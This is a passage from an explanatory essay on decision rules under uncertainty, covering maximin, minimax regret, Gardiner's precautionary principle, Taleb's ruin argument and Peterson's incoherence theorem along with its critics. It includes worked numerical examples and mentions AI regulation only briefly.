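The defenders can also point out that every rule has some fault of this kind. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can satisfy five plausible conditions at once. Two are row adjunction and column duplication. The other three are that preferences are transitive, that swapping the payoffs of two states makes no difference if neither is likelier, and that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in one.

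| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that states 2 and 3 are a single state and that C is not available. A yields 2 in state 1 and 1 in the combined state, while B yields 1 and 2, so they are equally good. They remain equally good when we split the combined state in two and add C. B and C are also equally good, because swapping B's payoffs in states 1 and 3 gives C. So A and C are equally good. But C is better than A in state 2 and just as good in the other two states, which is a contradiction.

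Maximin and minimax regret both rank A and C equally here, so both also break the condition that C should be better. Gustafsson uses the theorem to defend equal probabilities, arguing that every plausible rule depends on how people divide up the states. The theorem shows that minimax regret can't be rejected just for breaking an axiom, but it gives no reason why row adjunction should be the axiom to give up.

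Milnor's axioms also provide less support for either rule than they seem to. Puppe and Schlag point out that the usual proofs assume the same payoffs are possible in every state. Suppose a firm can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession, and only 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. Maximin compares the firm's plans by their results in the recession alone. A rule that compared them by their results in the boom alone would also satisfy all of the axioms for maximin. If the ranges of payoffs overlap, maximin is again the only rule that satisfies a slightly strengthened set of axioms.

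### Hansson's limits on maximin

Although Hansson defends maximin as the formal version of precaution, he draws four conclusions about it that limit its use.

Precaution requires the ministry to consider both the worst that could happen if it adds iron and the worst that could happen if it doesn't. Sunstein makes the same demand of strong precautionary principles. Unlike those principles, maximin still lets the ministry choose, because it compares the worst outcomes instead of forbidding every option that has a bad one.

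To apply the rule, the ministry must also be able to compare the values of the outcomes, since otherwise it can't tell which is worst. The lake example assumes that losing the lake is worse than poisoning the animals.

Maximin also depends on which outcomes count as possible. If the ministry dismisses the view that the lake may be doomed, the worst payoffs become −5 for adding iron and −12 for doing nothing, and maximin selects the iron. The choice therefore depends on whether the ministry takes one group of scientists seriously. Hansson holds that decision makers have to exclude far-fetched scenarios but that a principled way to do so is hard to find. Minimax regret gives the same recommendation with or without the doomed-lake scenario, because the largest regrets remain 5 and 7. But a far-fetched scenario with a large enough regret would determine its choice too. Clarke concedes that neither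 rule is entirely free of probabilities, because someone has to judge which states are plausible enough to include.

Finally, Hansson concludes that maximin depends on how people frame the decision, so decisions that are cautious individually may be incautious when combined. A doctor who considers only the patient in front of her might prescribe antibiotics for every sore throat, since the worst outcome without them is a dangerous infection. If every doctor does the same, resistant bacteria may make the drugs useless for everyone. Sandin and colleagues blame such results on narrow framing. A health ministry can avoid this by considering all patients together, but a single doctor cannot control what the others prescribe.

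Minimax regret can also lead to different choices depending on whether decisions are considered separately or together. Suppose there are twelve dying lakes, and the same opinion is right for all of them. A ministry that considers each lake separately adds iron to all twelve, so its total regret could reach 12 × 5 = 60. If it considers them together, it can add iron to seven and leave five alone. If the iron works, its regret is 5 × 7 = 35 for the five lakes it could have saved. If the iron is useless or unnecessary, its regret is 7 × 5 = 35 for the harm to animals at the other seven. This follows Manski's analysis of medical treatments, in which minimax regret leads a planner to divide patients between two treatments when it is uncertain which is better. Dividing the lakes would also show the ministry which opinion was right, although minimax regret doesn't count the value of this information.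 Under maximin, the ministry would still add no iron to any of the lakes.

### Which rule is more cautious

Maximin is by definition the more cautious rule if caution means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But if caution means taking measures against a threat, neither rule is always more cautious, as Clarke's formulas show for a remedy that costs C and a threat that would cause a loss of L.

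| | Remedy might fail | Remedy certain to work if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Never use it | Use it if L is more than C |
| Minimax regret | Use it if L is more than 2C | Use it if L is more than 2C |

Suppose everyone agrees that the iron would save the lake if the lake needed saving, and that the harm to the animals counts as −7. Maximin selects the iron, because its worst outcome is −7, compared with −12 for doing nothing. Minimax regret selects doing nothing, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for the iron. Each rule now selects the option that the other selected in the original example.

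Even the definition by worst outcomes doesn't settle the comparison when the decision maker knows a range of probabilities. Bouglet, Lanzi and Vergnaud (2006), in *Incertitude scientifique et décision publique*, compare two criteria a government could use to choose between economic development, which adds to capital and pollution, and protecting the environment. One scientific theory implies that the pollution does little damage, and another that it does a great deal. Research will show which theory is right before the next election.

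The first criterion is to maximise the lowest expected welfare over the range of probabilities. The second is to minimise the largest expected regret that voters will feel at the election. Bouglet and colleagues think politicians fear that voters will judge their decisions by what scientists have learned since. They call protection the more cautious choice because development leads to the worse outcome if the pessimistic theory is right.

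Suppose one round of development brings benefits of 10 and causes pollution damage of either 2 or 20, while protection is worth 0. Experts put the probability of the optimistic theory, under which the damage is 2, between 60% and 80%. The lowest expected welfare from development is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.8. This is more than the 0 from protection, so the first criterion selects development.

By the election, however, the capital may have lost most of its value while the pollution remains. Suppose a quarter of the benefits, worth 2.5, and four fifths of the damage, worth 1.6 under the optimistic theory or 16 under the pessimistic one, are still to come. Voters will feel a regret of 13.5 if the government chose development and the pessimistic theory is right, and a regret of 0.9 if it chose protection and the optimistic theory is right. The largest expected regrets are 0.4 × 13.5 = 5.4 for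 development and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for protection, so the second criterion selects protection.

Bouglet and colleagues prove that the regret criterion is more cautious than the first criterion when pollution outlasts capital and the range of probabilities is narrow. The two criteria lead to different choices only for intermediate probabilities, and a wider range can either increase or reduce the disagreement. With a single known probability, the regret criterion is the less cautious one when capital outlasts pollution, because voters still enjoy the benefits of development after much of the damage has passed. Bouglet and colleagues suggest that this may be why governments once did too little about factory smoke, which clears within hours or days, and may now do too much about longer-lasting pollution. They assume that the first criterion is the correct standard, and they warn against reading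 much into such a simple model.

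## When the worst case should decide

Following maximin, the ministry left its lake alone even when trying to save it would have cost almost nothing. Defenders of the rule therefore try to limit it to decisions where the worst case deserves that much weight. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most prominent attempt is the philosopher Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Sunstein quotes the choice Gardiner uses to introduce it.

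| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | You receive $100 | You get shot |
| Option B | You receive $50 | You get a slap on the wrist |

Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are. Maximin selects B, which seems sensible here because an extra $50 is not worth an unknown chance of a bullet. Sunstein points out that A might be better if it had a 99.99999% chance of paying $100 and B had the same chance of leading to the slap.

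### Gardiner's four conditions

Gardiner calls his proposal the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, after the political philosopher John Rawls. Decision makers should follow maximin when four conditions hold:

- Unknown probabilities: they cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- Little to gain: they care relatively little about anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
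- Unacceptable outcomes: the options that maximin rejects could lead to results they cannot accept.
- Realistic threats: the outcomes they consider are credible.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A family may have no idea how likely its own house is to burn down, but it will hardly miss the premium, it could not bear to lose the house, and it knows that houses burn. He thinks climate change and genetically modified crops also fit the conditions reasonably well. In his view, people who disagree about climate policy mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable.

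Requiring threats to be realistic excludes the far-fetched catastrophes that critics use to show that precaution forbids everything. But Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability, and the principle is meant for people who have no probabilities. He suggests Gardiner must mean that we can sometimes know that one outcome's chance is trivial, even if we can say nothing about the chances of others. Hansson had the same difficulty when he tried to limit which scenarios maximin should consider.

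*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle does not capture our intuitions about central cases, and that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation together capture them better. It also argues that these practices cannot be ranked by strength. If that is right, the four conditions describe one kind of precaution among several.

### Rawls and the choice of a society

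All the conditions except realistic threats come from the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999), first published in 1971. Rawls borrowed them from the economist William Fellner. He asks which principles of justice people would choose in the original position, an imaginary situation in which they do not know their own wealth, talents or position in society. He defends the principles a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign him his place.

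Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the people who are worst off. It resembles maximin because it judges a society by its worst position. Rawls says that maximin is not in general a suitable guide under uncertainty, but he argues that three special features of the original position make it reasonable there.

People in the original position have no basis for estimating probabilities, and they must be able to justify their choice to their descendants. Rawls's principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, so they have little reason to gamble for more. Other principles might lead to a society they would find intolerable. For example, some people have held that utilitarianism could justify slavery or serfdom if the benefits to everyone else were large enough.

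Rawls also gives a series of tables in which maximin eventually goes wrong.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | n |
| Row 2 | 1/n | 1 |

Maximin selects the second row for every n, because 1/n is greater than 0. If n is 2, this may be reasonable. If n is a million, following the rule means giving up a possible million to secure a millionth, and Rawls agrees that at some point this becomes irrational. Part of his answer is that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities. Gardiner's conditions answer the problem more directly, because for a large n there is a great deal to gain above the guaranteed minimum.

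Rawls adds that people in the original position cannot list the possible circumstances, so they face ignorance and not just uncertainty. He therefore claims only "a relation" between his principles and maximin. Gardiner's principle has the same problem, because it requires a guaranteed minimum, and a minimum calculated from an incomplete list of outcomes is not guaranteed.

### Harsanyi's job in Chicago

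In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) attacked Rawls's use of maximin with an example. You live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there to take it.

| | The plane crashes | The plane does not crash |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
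| Chicago job | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

Under maximin, you must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want to go to Chicago. Harsanyi adds that someone who followed the rule could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He attributes the problem to a lack of continuity. As the chance of a crash shrinks towards zero, the Chicago offer should become almost as attractive as the same job with a safe journey. Under maximin, it stays worse than the New York job until the chance is exactly zero, and then it suddenly becomes better.

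The most direct answer to this objection is that Gardiner's principle applies only when the probabilities are unknown. Accident records show roughly how often planes crash, so the principle doesn't apply to the flight. It doesn't apply to crossing a street either. The principle also requires that there be little to gain, which isn't true in the Chicago case because the traveller cares a great deal about the better job.

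Rawls had already said that maximin suits only special situations, and Harsanyi replied that the rule gives reasonable advice only when it leads to about the same expected utility as maximising expected utility would. Gardiner's example partly supports Harsanyi. Suppose each dollar counts as 1, the slap as −1 and the bullet as −1,000,000. Even if B were certain to lead to the slap, A would have the higher expected utility only if its chance of a bullet were below about one in 10,000. For any larger chance, both rules select B.

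But to use this result, you have to know whether the chance is above or below one in 10,000. Harsanyi was a Bayesian, and Bayesians think a rational person can always supply a probability, if only a personal one. The economist Milton Friedman similarly held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices from which an observer could infer probabilities, for example about strangers and mysterious noises. This doesn't mean that the dogs know the odds or that anyone should rely on their estimates.

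Sunstein uses the same point against economists who say that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Someone who knew a chance was tiny and still refused to accept it would have that aversion, but maximin's defenders are talking about people who don't know the chance. He accepts the objection when regulators know that the probability falls within a narrow range. If the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, for example, maximin could require them to remove the risk at any price.

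*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution is better justified by avoidance of risk than by aversion to unknown probabilities. It allows bad outcomes to get extra weight, but not all the weight, so a cautious traveller could give a crash more weight than its probability and still fly to Chicago if the job were good enough. The absence of probabilities would then matter less than Gardiner supposes.

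### Repeated chances of ruin

Another argument for letting the worst case decide applies even when the probability of the worst case is known and small. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call it ruin when a gambler loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the game. For a society, ruin would be something like human extinction. They argue that anyone who keeps accepting the same small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined.

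The probability of surviving a series of trials is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. If each trial carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. As the number of trials grows, the chance of survival approaches zero. Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine chance of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

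This depends on the chance staying high enough from one trial to the next. Suppose the explorer learns as she goes, and her chance of ruin on trial number k is 0.001 ÷ k². It is one in 1,000 on the first trial, one in 4,000 on the second and one in 9,000 on the third. Her chance of ever being ruined cannot exceed the sum of all these chances:

0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.001 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0016

So she has a better than 99.8% chance of surviving even if she explores forever.

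| Number of trials | Survival if the chance stays at 0.001 | Survival if the chance is 0.001 ÷ k² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.85% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.84% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.84% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.84% |

Repetition alone therefore does not make an explorer's ruin certain. When trials are independent and none is certain to be fatal, ruin is certain in the long run only if the chances of ruin on the individual trials add up to infinity. Even then, it may take too long to matter. If the chance of ruin on trial k is 0.001 ÷ k, ruin is certain eventually, but the explorer's chance of survival would take more than 10³⁰⁰ trials to drop to a half.

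The argument still holds against a policy of approving every new technology that carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin. Surviving the earlier technologies does not by itself make the next one safer. Taleb and colleagues compare people who cite a record of past safety to someone who thinks Russian roulette is safe because the gun did not fire last time. If the chance of ruin is constant, it takes about 3,000 safe trials to rule out a chance as high as one in a thousand with 95% confidence. The chance falls only if the explorer learns something that helps her avoid the deadly options.

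### Harm that can spread

Taleb and colleagues apply this reasoning only to harm that can spread through a whole system. For local harm, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A pedestrian can die crossing a street, but her mistake doesn't kill everyone else, so they reject the charge that their principle would keep people at home. They also think small amounts of nuclear energy need only careful risk management, because an accident would do limited damage of a kind scientists have studied extensively.

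They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because the plants can cross with wild relatives and spread uncontrollably, and farmers grow them over enormous areas. In 2014, almost 90% of corn and 94% of soybeans in the United States were genetically modified. In traditional breeding, by contrast, a harmful variety would usually die out locally before it could spread.

This test is useful when the hazards are unknown because, according to Taleb and colleagues, scientists can establish whether harm could spread without knowing what the harm would be. CFCs would probably have failed the test before anyone had thought of an ozone hole, because the gases mix through the whole atmosphere. But the test can raise false alarms, since many harmless things also spread. Polywater, which turned out not to exist, would have failed it as well.

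Plant scientists object that the route to ruin must be biologically possible. The Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia reads the paper as describing a crop so desirable that farmers plant it worldwide, until a new disease destroys it and humanity starves. The lab says this story ignores biological constraints. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), a reply to another critic who raised biological questions, Taleb and colleagues stress that their analysis was never a statistical one based on biological experiments.

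They also worry about routes to ruin that nobody has thought of, so their case does not depend on the single story that the Parrott Lab criticises. But Gardiner's principle requires a threat to be credible, and the fact that something can generally spread is weak evidence that it can cause ruin. Sunstein says that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples for maximin, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

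### When refusing is dangerous too

Supporters of genetically modified crops argue that refusing them could cause famine. Taleb and colleagues call this argument a deceitful strategy and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies. They say the United States turns over 40% of its corn into ethanol, which could instead feed two thirds of a billion people. They also point to ordinary vitamin supplements in food as another way to relieve the vitamin A deficiency that "golden rice" is meant to address.

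These reasons suggest that the crops are unnecessary, but they don't answer the general objection that refusing a technology can also risk ruin. Suppose a crop disease has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying civilisation, and a new technology would halve that chance but has a one-time 5% chance of causing ruin itself. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37% without the technology and about 58% (0.95 × 0.61) with it. The technology improves the odds as long as its own chance of causing ruin is below about 39%.

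When both options could end in ruin, treating ruin as an infinite loss, as Taleb and colleagues do, doesn't help society choose between them. Any chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite, so both options look equally bad even when one is clearly more likely to end in ruin. Society would have to compare the probabilities instead, and often it does not know them.

Taleb and colleagues would probably distrust the technology anyway. They warn that interventions meant to prevent harm are likely to create new dangers, and they prefer to remove the source of a threat. They argue partly from nature's record of surviving trillions of variations over three billion years, but that record is less reassuring about threats people have created recently. They themselves say that global trade and travel now let shocks spread much further, so leaving things as they are may not be a safe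 fallback.

### Break-even analysis

Sunstein looks for ways regulators can decide without treating the worst case as decisive. One is break-even analysis, in which they work out how large a measure's benefits would have to be to justify its costs. In his example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can assign probabilities within that range, but the rule is worth having even if the benefits are only $150 million. Similarly, if a new technology, such as some use of AI, would cost society $500 million and bring between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits, banning it would be a mistake.

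Regulators can also calculate a break-even probability. Suppose that banning a technology would give up $900 million in benefits and prevent a possible harm of $90 billion. The ban breaks even if the probability of harm is 1%. If experts can say only that the probability is between 2% and 5%, that is enough to justify the ban. A range of 0.1% to 5% would not settle the matter.

The method fails under what Sunstein calls pure uncertainty. He imagines a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion. The costs could even include human extinction, the benefits could even reach $2 trillion, and there are no probabilities for any of these outcomes. He thinks such cases do arise in regulation, but rarely, because officials can usually narrow the range. He sees no basis for saying whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%,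 20%, 40% or 60%.

### Three problems with removing the worst case

Sunstein sees three serious problems with maximin, which might seem the natural rule for a technology like this. Removing the worst case may impose high costs and risks, may eliminate large benefits or even "miracles", and may create new uncertain risks. Gardiner's conditions deal with each problem, but mostly by making his principle inapplicable.

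| Problem | Gardiner's condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High costs and risks | Little to gain | The principle doesn't apply if people care about what the precaution costs |
| Lost benefits | Little to gain | It doesn't apply if the benefits matter to people |
| New uncertain risks | Realistic threats, unacceptable outcomes | It doesn't apply if the precaution has a credible and unacceptable outcome of its own |

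Climate policy shows how much people can disagree about costs. Sunstein thinks it implausible that governments care very little about what they would lose by following maximin, since energy prices would rise and many people would become poorer or lose their jobs. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) cites an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of output. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that with such a loss Americans' income would double by 2062 instead of 2060. It is much easier to call this two-year delay a small loss for a rich country as a whole than for a family that cannot afford heating.

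For AI, the lost benefits are the main difficulty. Sunstein says that removing AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner's principle applies only when there is little to gain, so if people care about these gains, it does not apply to AI. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the economist Aldred takes this condition to be met when some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On his interpretation, if extinction is such an outcome, the principle can apply to AI however large the benefits.

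The principle requires a precaution whose worst outcome is acceptable, so new risks created by the precaution are a problem. Suppose a government bans a powerful kind of AI, and developers move to a country with weaker rules. If this could credibly lead to the same catastrophe, the ban does not guarantee an acceptable outcome. If the danger is far-fetched, the government can ignore it, because the principle covers only realistic threats. That limit also excludes any danger nobody has thought of, whether it comes from the technology or from the ban.

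This partly supports another of Sunstein's objections, that the principle is close to trivial. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they would pay it without needing a principle to tell them to. Real disputes are about expensive precautions. Gardiner's principle does help with moderately expensive ones, where people would notice the cost but care little about it compared with the danger.

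For harder cases, Sunstein recommends roughly comparing how much worse the worst case is with how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the probabilities. A regulator following maximin would ban the technology. Sunstein would allow it if society can easily absorb the loss. His comparison requires regulators to measure how far apart the outcomes are.

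Maximin also becomes more expensive when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still extremely bad hazards, some with a probability of 90%. The society can remove any of them at a high price. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for disasters that are almost sure to happen.

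Sunstein finds some support for a compromise in experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose principles for distributing income. Most rejected both Rawls's difference principle and simply maximising the average, and preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Sunstein thinks a sensible society might treat hazards the same way, protecting itself against especially bad outcomes without always choosing maximin. He does not say where the minimum should lie, and he doubts that decision theory can settle the hardest cases. But when a real catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, even if some turn out to have been unnecessary.

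## Peterson's proof that precaution is incoherent

Sunstein's compromise would protect people against especially bad outcomes and still let them weigh the cost of protection. In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson published a theorem that challenges such compromises. It shows that even a very weak precautionary rule is inconsistent with three other conditions on rational choice taken together.

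*The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson 2007) restates the conditions for readers outside decision theory. Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is worse than some cut-off, which may be vague.

- Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, a rational person prefers the act that is less likely to do so.
- Archimedes: if a nonfatal outcome becomes likelier at the expense of a better one, some decrease in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
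- Total order: a rational person can compare any two acts, and if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another in every state and better in one, she prefers it.

The theorem requires only rankings of outcomes and of their likelihoods, but the clash is easier to see with numbers.

### Six drugs

Peterson explains the Archimedes condition using the examples of a headache, a fever and death. Suppose a patient must take one of six drugs, each of which causes exactly one of these. The patient counts a headache as 0, a fever as a loss of 1 and death as a loss of 10,000.

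| Drug | Chance of fever | Chance of death | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2 in 100,000 | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 3 in 100,000 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 40% | 4 in 100,000 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| 4 | 30% | 5 in 100,000 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| 5 | 20% | 6 in 100,000 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| 6 | 10% | 7 in 100,000 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 |

If she switches from drug 2 to drug 1, a fever becomes more likely and a headache less likely, but her chance of dying falls by 1 in 100,000. For her, the lower risk of death exactly offsets the shift from headache to fever, which is the kind of balance that Archimedes requires, so she ranks the drugs equally. But drug 2 is more likely to kill her, so precaution requires her to prefer drug 1, which contradicts the equal ranking.

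A defender of precaution might reply that a difference of 1 in 100,000 is too small to matter. Peterson's 2006 paper allows for this with a weaker version of the condition, which applies only if both fatal outcomes have a non-negligible probability and one act is "sufficiently" more likely than the other to be fatal. If the difference must be at least 5 in 100,000, for example, the condition doesn't apply to drugs 1 and 2.

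Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that a chain of small trade-offs produces the contradiction again. Drug 2 is at least as good as drug 1, drug 3 is at least as good as drug 2, and so on up to drug 6. By transitivity, drug 6 is at least as good as drug 1. But the chance of death is 5 in 100,000 higher with drug 6, so precaution requires the patient to prefer drug 1. She could avoid the contradiction by refusing to go from drug 3 to drug 4, but that step adds the same risk of death and brings the same benefit as the two she has already accepted.

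This proof doesn't use dominance, and it needs only a weak form of Archimedes, in which a benefit at least makes up for some added risk of catastrophe. Steel had rejected the original condition because people who reason with rough categories, such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence", cannot say what would exactly balance a risk. They can still recognise a benefit that is clearly large enough. Stefánsson gives the example of AI research, which most people support despite warnings of catastrophe because they expect it to reduce traffic deaths and improve diagnoses.

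### A rule for beliefs

Peterson considers the other three conditions fundamental, so he gives up precaution as a rule for choosing actions. He keeps it as a rule for what decision makers should believe, and illustrates the difference with a drug trial.

In March 2006, researchers in London gave TGN1412, a new anti-inflammatory antibody, to six healthy volunteers at almost the same time. All six soon became critically ill. Peterson thinks a precautionary rule for actions would prohibit most clinical trials, because nobody can discover all of a drug's harmful effects without giving it to people. A precautionary rule for beliefs would have told the researchers to regard the antibody as dangerous until they had sound evidence that it was safe. They might then have waited to see how the first volunteer reacted before giving the drug to the others.

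Under this rule, as with toxicologists' safety margins, a false alarm is better than a missed hazard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that giving extra weight to evidence of harm could distort people's view of the world and eventually do more harm than good. Peterson partly avoids this by applying the rule to decision makers and not to scientists. But someone who regards every new drug as dangerous still has to decide whether to test one, and a rule about beliefs doesn't determine how much danger she should accept.

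### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of the proof but attacks three of its premises.

Peterson's proof assumes that the possible outcomes are known. Boyer-Kassem points out that many writers consider precaution most important under ignorance, as with CFCs before anyone had thought of an ozone hole. Peterson answered that the outcomes and their likelihoods only need to have a ranking, whether or not the decision maker knows it. Boyer-Kassem accepts this for likelihoods but not for values, because some outcomes may be impossible to compare however much people learn (*The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, 2017). Peterson's answer saves the theorem, but the theorem still isn't much use to a regulator who has no idea what the ranking is. Stefánsson concedes that his own results don't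 cover decisions in which nobody can compare likelihoods at all. He adds that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise rule, precautionary or not, for people who know that their list of outcomes is incomplete.

Boyer-Kassem also objects to Peterson's wording of precaution, which compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines two ways of repairing a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose the first method kills the repair team only if one particular fault is present, which has a probability of 20%. The second kills them if any of five other faults is present, each with a probability of 8%. Peterson's condition favours the second method because 8% is less than 20%, although the second method's total chance of killing the team is 40%.

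Stefánsson answers that the five faults have the same result and should count as one state. But the five faults might lead to slightly different disasters, and Boyer-Kassem asks which of these we should merge, and why. Stefánsson's better answer is to apply the condition only when each act has a single possible fatal outcome. Any broader precautionary rule should give the same advice in these simple cases, so a contradiction there is a problem for the broader rule too.

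The most important objection is to the Archimedes condition. Someone who thinks some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to outweigh has already rejected this condition, so Boyer-Kassem sees nothing incoherent in that view. He thinks the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and that choosing between them is a question of values.

This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but a patient who rejects even the weak form of Archimedes must refuse any added chance of death that counts as sufficient, whatever she would gain by accepting it. Stefánsson considers a ban on all such trade-offs too implausible to deserve serious discussion. Many defenders of precaution would agree, since they usually dismiss absolutist readings of the principle as unfair.

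### At least once or never

Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to values that have no common scale, such as money and human lives. Stewart does so by replacing preferences with judgements about which options are acceptable. Two options can both be acceptable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. His version of precaution makes an option unacceptable whenever its chance of catastrophe is sufficiently higher than the alternative's. His version of Archimedes requires only one pair of options in which the option with the sufficiently higher chance is acceptable.

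The proof then takes only a few lines and requires neither dominance nor a total order. Defenders of precaution therefore can't avoid the result by appealing to incommensurable values. But the result also supports Boyer-Kassem's diagnosis. One premise allows a trade-off at least once and the other never allows it, so they unsurprisingly conflict.

Stewart also generalises another of Peterson's theorems, about a stricter rule under which two acts that are equally likely to end in catastrophe are equally good. Suppose two reactors each have a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. An accident at the first would probably kill a thousand people but might kill a million, while at the second a million deaths would be more likely than a thousand. The rule treats the reactors as equally good, but the first is plainly better. A defender of the rule can easily fix this by letting other considerations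 break ties.

### Catastrophe first, other value second

The philosophers Bartha and DesRoches, and later Steel and Bartha, developed a rule that breaks ties in this way. It uses lexical utilities, which rank options as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The decision maker compares options by their chance of catastrophe, and considers their other value only if the chances are equal. The ranking is consistent because the rule drops the Archimedes condition.

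The cost shows up when the chances are tiny.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.0 in a billion | 1,000 |
| Option B | 0.9 in a billion | 1 |

The rule selects B, and would still select it if A's gain were a trillion units. The difference in risk is one in ten billion. A society that faced this choice ten billion times and always chose B could expect to avoid one catastrophe and forgo about ten trillion units of gain. Harsanyi made a similar complaint about maximin, using the example of the flight to Chicago.

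With exact probabilities, ties are so rare that the gain would almost never matter. The decision maker could treat any two chances within 0.2 in a billion of each other as tied, which would let her choose A. But then 1.0 ties with 1.2, and 1.2 with 1.4, while 1.0 does not tie with 1.4, so the problem with the six drugs returns. Rounding every chance to the nearest billionth avoids this, but then 1.6 ties with 2.4 and not with 1.4, which is closer to it.

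Stewart considers the opposite order for someone who knows only a range of probabilities. This person first keeps every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the range, then chooses from these the option whose lowest expected utility across the range is highest. Precaution then affects only the choice among options that might maximize expected utility, which may be too little for its strongest supporters.

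For example, suppose a flood will hit one of two villages, and the chance that it hits the northern one is between 20% and 80%. A council has enough sandbags to save ten houses in one village, or to divide them and save four houses wherever the flood strikes. A cautious council might reasonably prefer to divide them, because that guarantees four houses, while protecting one village might save only two on average. But Stewart's rule eliminates the divided plan at the first step, because at every probability in the range, protecting one of the villages saves at least five houses on average.

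### Chances too small to count

Peterson had earlier proposed a precautionary rule that removes any option whose outcome could fall below a set level. Another rule is then used to choose among the rest. The lexical rule selects between A and B, but Peterson's earlier rule removes both because each has some chance of catastrophe. It would remove all six drugs too. Since almost any action has some minute chance of disaster, the rule is usable only with a probability threshold, such as the *de minimis* level that Sandin and colleagues proposed. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic serves the same purpose without a number. Some learning algorithms give a numerical safety limit priority over reward.

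Stefánsson examines a precautionary rule that sets a fixed threshold for the chance of catastrophe. If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes and only one exceeds the threshold, the other is better. With a threshold of 4 in 100,000, drugs 1 to 3 are all better than drugs 4 to 6. The rule is compatible with transitivity because it breaks the chain between drugs 3 and 4. But it doesn't explain why the patient may accept one more death in 100,000 twice and not a third time. It also doesn't distinguish between two options that are both above the threshold, even if one is far more dangerous.

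The rule also creates a practical problem. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and farmers apply to use twenty pesticides. Each has an independent 0.8 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so each passes. Together, even if they don't interact, their chance of causing a catastrophe is about 16 in 10,000, so the set fails. Stefánsson points out that to avoid this, a regulator would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever submit, which is impossible. If she kept a running total instead, she would approve the first pesticide and refuse the second, although they are equally dangerous.

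How people describe a danger can matter as much as its size. A reactor with a 3-in-10,000 chance of meltdown exceeds the same threshold. If its owner instead lists ten separate causes of meltdown, each with a 0.3-in-10,000 chance, every cause falls below the threshold. The regulator can insist on adding the chances together, but she then needs a principle for deciding which dangers to group, as in Boyer-Kassem's example of the leak.

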